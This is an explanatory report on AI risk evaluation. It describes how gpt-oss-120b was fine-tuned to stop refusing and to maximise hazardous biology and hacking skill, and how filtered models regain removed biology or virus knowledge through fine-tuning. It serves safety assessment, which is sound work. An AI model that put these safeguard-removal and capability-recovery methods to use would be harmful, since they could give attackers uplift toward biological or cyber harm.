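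A developer can reasonably stop trying new recipes once several in a row, each well tuned and different in a major way, have failed to raise the best score by a margin set in advance. The developer can then give a separate team the starting model and the same budget, without sharing its own data, code or settings. If that team reaches about the same score, the plateau is less likely to be caused by a bottleneck in the first team's recipes.

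## Fine-tuning runs on biology and cybersecurity capabilities

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to be as capable as possible at hazardous biology and hacking tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the work. OpenAI wanted to know whether an outsider could train the released model past the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model crosses the biology threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

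The imagined outsider has technical expertise, good RL infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. At $4 per GPU-hour, $1 million would buy 250,000 hours, two and a half times as many as the longest RL run in Khatri and colleagues' study used. Wallace and colleagues don't report how much compute their runs used, but they used OpenAI's internal RL system, which is probably better than what most outsiders have.

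### Biology results

The researchers first used RL to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. For the biology version, they combined this with training on web browsing and on public, in-house and synthetic biology questions. Scores on many biology tests rose substantially during the run. The table compares the final model with human experts, using expert scores from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

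| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response (long written answers on biological threats) | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit Knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in published laboratory protocols) | 54%; 42% for the median expert | Below both |
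| TroubleshootingBench (finding errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the experts |

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to browsing and the removal of refusals. The released model scores zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refuses every question, so a large part of the gain on that test came from letting the model use knowledge it already had. They also report results for a version trained only to stop refusing, so readers can see how much the rest of the biology training added.

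The protocol results are the best evidence of a real limit. Early experiments had shown that debugging protocols was the model's weakest area compared with experts, so the researchers built a training set for it by having another model plant errors in existing protocols. The fine-tuned model still fell short of expert level. But the tests are small. With one attempt at each question, a score near the expert level has a standard error of about 6.7 points on TroubleshootingBench, which has 52 questions, and about 4.7 points on ProtocolQA, which has 108.

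OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, an earlier model it had judged to be below the High threshold. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. The one-point lead is uncertain because o3 was ahead on Tacit Knowledge too in OpenAI's model card, which reports results for the release version rather than a near-final checkpoint.

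SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight competitor, with browsing. According to the model card, SecureBio's wider assessment, which included agent tasks and manual probing, placed the model below o3 in reliability and depth.

The researchers used more computation at test time on Tacit Knowledge by having the model answer each question several times and taking the most common answer, but the score did not improve. This tests only one way of using more computation, and only on a multiple-choice test. An outsider working on an open-ended problem could check partial results or try different approaches.

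Restoring the biology text that OpenAI removed from pretraining might also increase gpt-oss's biology capability. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general abilities but didn't have its biology data reduced in this way. After similar refusal training, the two models scored about the same on biology. The researchers suggest that an outsider might therefore not gain much quickly by adding biology text, but they also say their study could have underestimated gpt-oss because it didn't include further pretraining. The comparison with o4-mini can't isolate the effect of the missing data because the models may differ in other ways.

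### Cybersecurity results

The researchers trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, mostly at high-school and university level. In these challenges, the solver has to break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers used Cybench, a separate public set of challenges, to decide when to stop training, and kept professional-level challenges for the final test.

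The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. It scored 3 percentage points below o3 on these challenges, according to the model card. On five cyber ranges, every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues report some successes with hints, but the model card reports none.

A zero on a cyber range is weak evidence that a model lacks the skills involved, because each scenario requires it to get several steps right. The number of attempts also matters. The model card describes 30 trials for each evaluation. If that means 30 per scenario, zero successes are still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10% per attempt, by the rule of three. A model near that limit would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve attempts.

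Other methods added at most four percentage points. The researchers tried SFT on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and also had gpt-oss reword those solutions in case the other model's style was making them hard to learn from. Neither version helped. Letting the model propose several next actions at each step and choose the best produced only minor gains.

An attacker can also retry a challenge many times. To estimate how much this would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula

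pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)),

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for attempts at the same challenge to succeed or fail together. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, repeated attempts add less. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges.

The paper doesn't give the fitted values, but an example shows how sensitive such an estimate can be to α. With p at 20%, independent attempts would reach 75% after seven tries. With α at 0.31, it would take about 360 tries, compared with about 185 at 0.35 and about 870 at 0.27. The model card describes 16 attempts per challenge. If the fit used the same number, the estimate of 367 extrapolates to about 23 times as many attempts as the data covers. The formula also assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge, which may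 be false.

Wallace and colleagues think needing hundreds of attempts would deter someone who is attacking a live system and wants to avoid detection. A well-resourced group searching open-source code for vulnerabilities could work offline and might find hundreds of attempts practical.

### Why the hacking training added so little

Browsing and the removal of refusals were the two main sources of improvement in biology, but neither helped much with hacking. The original gpt-oss already complied with every request in the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and it found information that helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

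Most failures the researchers saw came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent. It wasted time on slow commands, misunderstood the time limits on its tools, abandoned promising approaches and guessed answers too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as a general agent before release, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that training on hacking challenges changed little.

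This explanation makes the flat result less reassuring. Guessing too early looks much like submitting an unchecked answer with budget left, which METR's guidelines classify as a "spurious" failure that is easy to fix. Better tools might also easily fix some of the time-limit problems. An outsider could therefore raise the model's hacking score by improving its general behaviour as an agent, without teaching it anything about security.

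Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their tools were basic. They cite other work in which performance improved with scaffolds that track progress and pass tasks to helper agents, and suggest that specialist security software might also help. They also describe their training data as relatively small and incomplete. It covered cryptography puzzles well, for example, but included no real-world attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities.

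### The gpt-oss study as a test of saturation

A figure in the study plots a biology score against the number of RL steps. According to its caption, training pushed the model past the expert score on Gryphon Free Response. The text contains no claim that the score had stopped rising. The appendices describe the tests, the mix of hacking challenges and the formula for repeated attempts, but contain no experiment that varies the amount of training.

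| Check for saturation | What Wallace and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Training steps | A biology curve with a linear horizontal axis |
| Number of examples | No comparison of different amounts |
| Compute | No comparison and no total |
| Different recipes | Refusal training alone and with biology training; short trials of SFT and scaffolding for cybersecurity |
| Repeated training runs | None; the confidence intervals come from resampling test results |

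The biology curve starts with a model that refuses most questions on the Gryphon test, so its early rise is a poor measure of how fast the model was learning biology. A curve for the version that no longer refuses would be more informative, ideally with separate lines for ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, where the model still fell short.

Using Cybench for early stopping kept the final test separate from decisions about training, which is good practice. But early stopping could end a run before a late jump like the one in Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria experiment, and the paper doesn't report how long the researchers waited for an improvement.

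METR (2025), SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the methods before release. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI incorporated nine. In one of the six it marked as most urgent, METR asked for plots showing how performance changed with more computation at test time, and OpenAI supplied them. METR did not ask for scores against training effort in any of the six. OpenAI also checked the training settings with its own researchers and changed some of the settings, but it published no comparison of the results.

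The review had a narrow scope. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR needed the company's approval to publish its account. METR also did not assess what a better-resourced group could do, and gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and then releases the new weights.

METR's more basic concern was that OpenAI didn't share its internal thresholds for High biological capability or the reasoning behind them, though it told its reviewers that it had registered the thresholds before the tests. Readers therefore can't measure the remaining margin the way the invented developer did when it compared 41% with 60%.

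OpenAI argued for release on the grounds that o3 was below the High threshold and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally no better than o3. This argument didn't depend on a plateau. The comparison with o3 is reasonable evidence about the model after the training OpenAI gave it, but not about whether more training or another recipe could take it well past o3.

OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the danger from open-weight models already available, because at least one of them scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests. The researchers hadn't fine-tuned those models for dangerous tasks, so the comparison probably understated what outsiders could already do. If further training could still improve gpt-oss, this argument holds up better than the comparison with o3, as long as the competing models would improve by a similar amount. However, Wallace and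 colleagues warn that if every developer relied on this argument, a series of small steps could still make open models very dangerous.

### Long fine-tuning runs on filtered models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, filtering documents related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. This is closer to teaching a new skill than to bringing out an existing one. The unfiltered model provides a reference score, much as the password did in the experiments with locked models.

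The researchers used questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test of knowledge related to biological weapons but not itself considered harmful. They found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test. To reduce the effect of such tricks, they used 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. In a second version, with 1,076 questions, they measured how well the model predicted each answer separately.

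Fine-tuning lasted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which the researchers say is more steps and more unique examples than any comparable earlier study used. The filtered models showed "substantial resistance" throughout. Safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after pretraining.

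The 305 million tokens on the horizontal axis came from two passes through the same documents, so the second half of each run added no new text.

The plotted scores are averages of four runs, two that trained all the weights and two that used LoRA. The paper reports the same learning rate for both methods, which may not have suited both. Averaging could also make the safeguard look stronger than it would be against an attacker who kept the best run. O'Brien and colleagues do show the spread between runs, and they describe their attacks as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

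Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) read the endpoint differently in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, citing the same experiment as showing that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps. They estimate that a single run would cost about $50 in chip time. A model that had fully recovered by step 10,000 would no longer be resisting at that point, so the two readings aren't equivalent. On either reading, the experiment doesn't show where the score would settle with more training.

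O'Brien and colleagues call 10,000 steps "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. The team thinks good data may be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, according to their creators, and truly hazardous material might be harder to collect.

An outsider could also avoid some of this training by giving the model the information directly. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts without the abstract of a relevant paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding another safeguard, circuit-breaking, prevented this at first, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the abstracts. A low score on questions without reference material therefore doesn't establish what the model could do with a search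 tool. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), there are no known direct tests of whether large models without expertise in a subject are worse at using retrieved information on complex tasks.

### Recovery curves in 2026

Published curves of dangerous-capability scores against training effort still seem rare, particularly for the largest models. Several studies from 2026 measure how quickly fine-tuning restores knowledge that researchers had removed, but they use much smaller models or harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge.

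Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences instead of text and can help predict how a mutation affects a protein. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some of them on data without viral proteins. They then fine-tuned these filtered models on the missing proteins until these matched unfiltered models of the same size. The table gives the compute this fine-tuning took, in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations).

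| Model size (parameters) | To recover prediction of viral sequences | To recover prediction of mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | Less than 0.04 | Less than 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | Less than 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | 4.8 to 7.1 |

The ranges reflect the gaps between saved checkpoints. Even the most expensive recovery would cost only $47 to $79 in chip time. For mutation effects, the low figures for small models are not very informative, because filtering had a statistically significant effect only on the two largest models.

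A shorter test could have been misleading. Each of these runs lasted 5,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens, which is roughly 24 exaFLOPs for the 3-billion-parameter model. At 14 exaFLOPs, more than halfway through, the model had not yet recovered its ability to predict viral sequences. A tester who stopped halfway could have reported that the safeguard held, although further training removed it before the end of the run.

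Recovery made the 650-million-parameter model slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins: its loss on them rose by 0.011 to 0.026 nats. The gap that training closed on viral proteins was more than ten times as large. The side effect would matter little to someone interested only in viruses.

The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, filtered its training data to exclude the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Black and colleagues (2025) showed that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes improved some potentially dangerous capabilities. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the lost performance fine-tuning restored.

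In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed medical documents from the pretraining data of models with up to about 1 billion parameters. For some models, they also periodically adjusted the weights throughout pretraining to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of biomedical papers each model had to be trained on to match the loss of an unfiltered model.

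| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens |

For each model, Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate and schedule that reached the target with the least data, so the differences are less likely to come from badly tuned attacks. They also averaged the token counts over three fine-tuning seeds. With suppression, the largest model took about 20 times as much data to retrain as with filtering alone. But training that model on 2.09 million tokens still takes only about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or roughly half a minute on the chip assumed earlier.

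The filtered medical models recovered after about 100,000 tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance up to 305 million. The models and datasets differ, but the choice of test may account for much of the gap. A model can get better at predicting biomedical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, while the WMDP questions require particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi's results also depend on the measure. They continued training their two largest models well after the loss on biomedical papers had reached the target, and the models with suppression still predicted answers to medical questions less well than those with filtering alone.

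Some researchers choose fine-tuning settings that make the score level off. *RepSelect* (2026) tests a method for removing knowledge from models with 8 and 9 billion parameters after pretraining. The paper tuned the attacks' learning rate so that relearning levelled off within ten passes through the data, and reported the worst result from any pass. This avoids stopping while the score is still climbing, but another learning rate might recover more knowledge given more time or new data. *RepSelect* also tuned its safeguard against the standard fine-tuning attack, so the safeguard may perform better against that attack than against one it had never faced.
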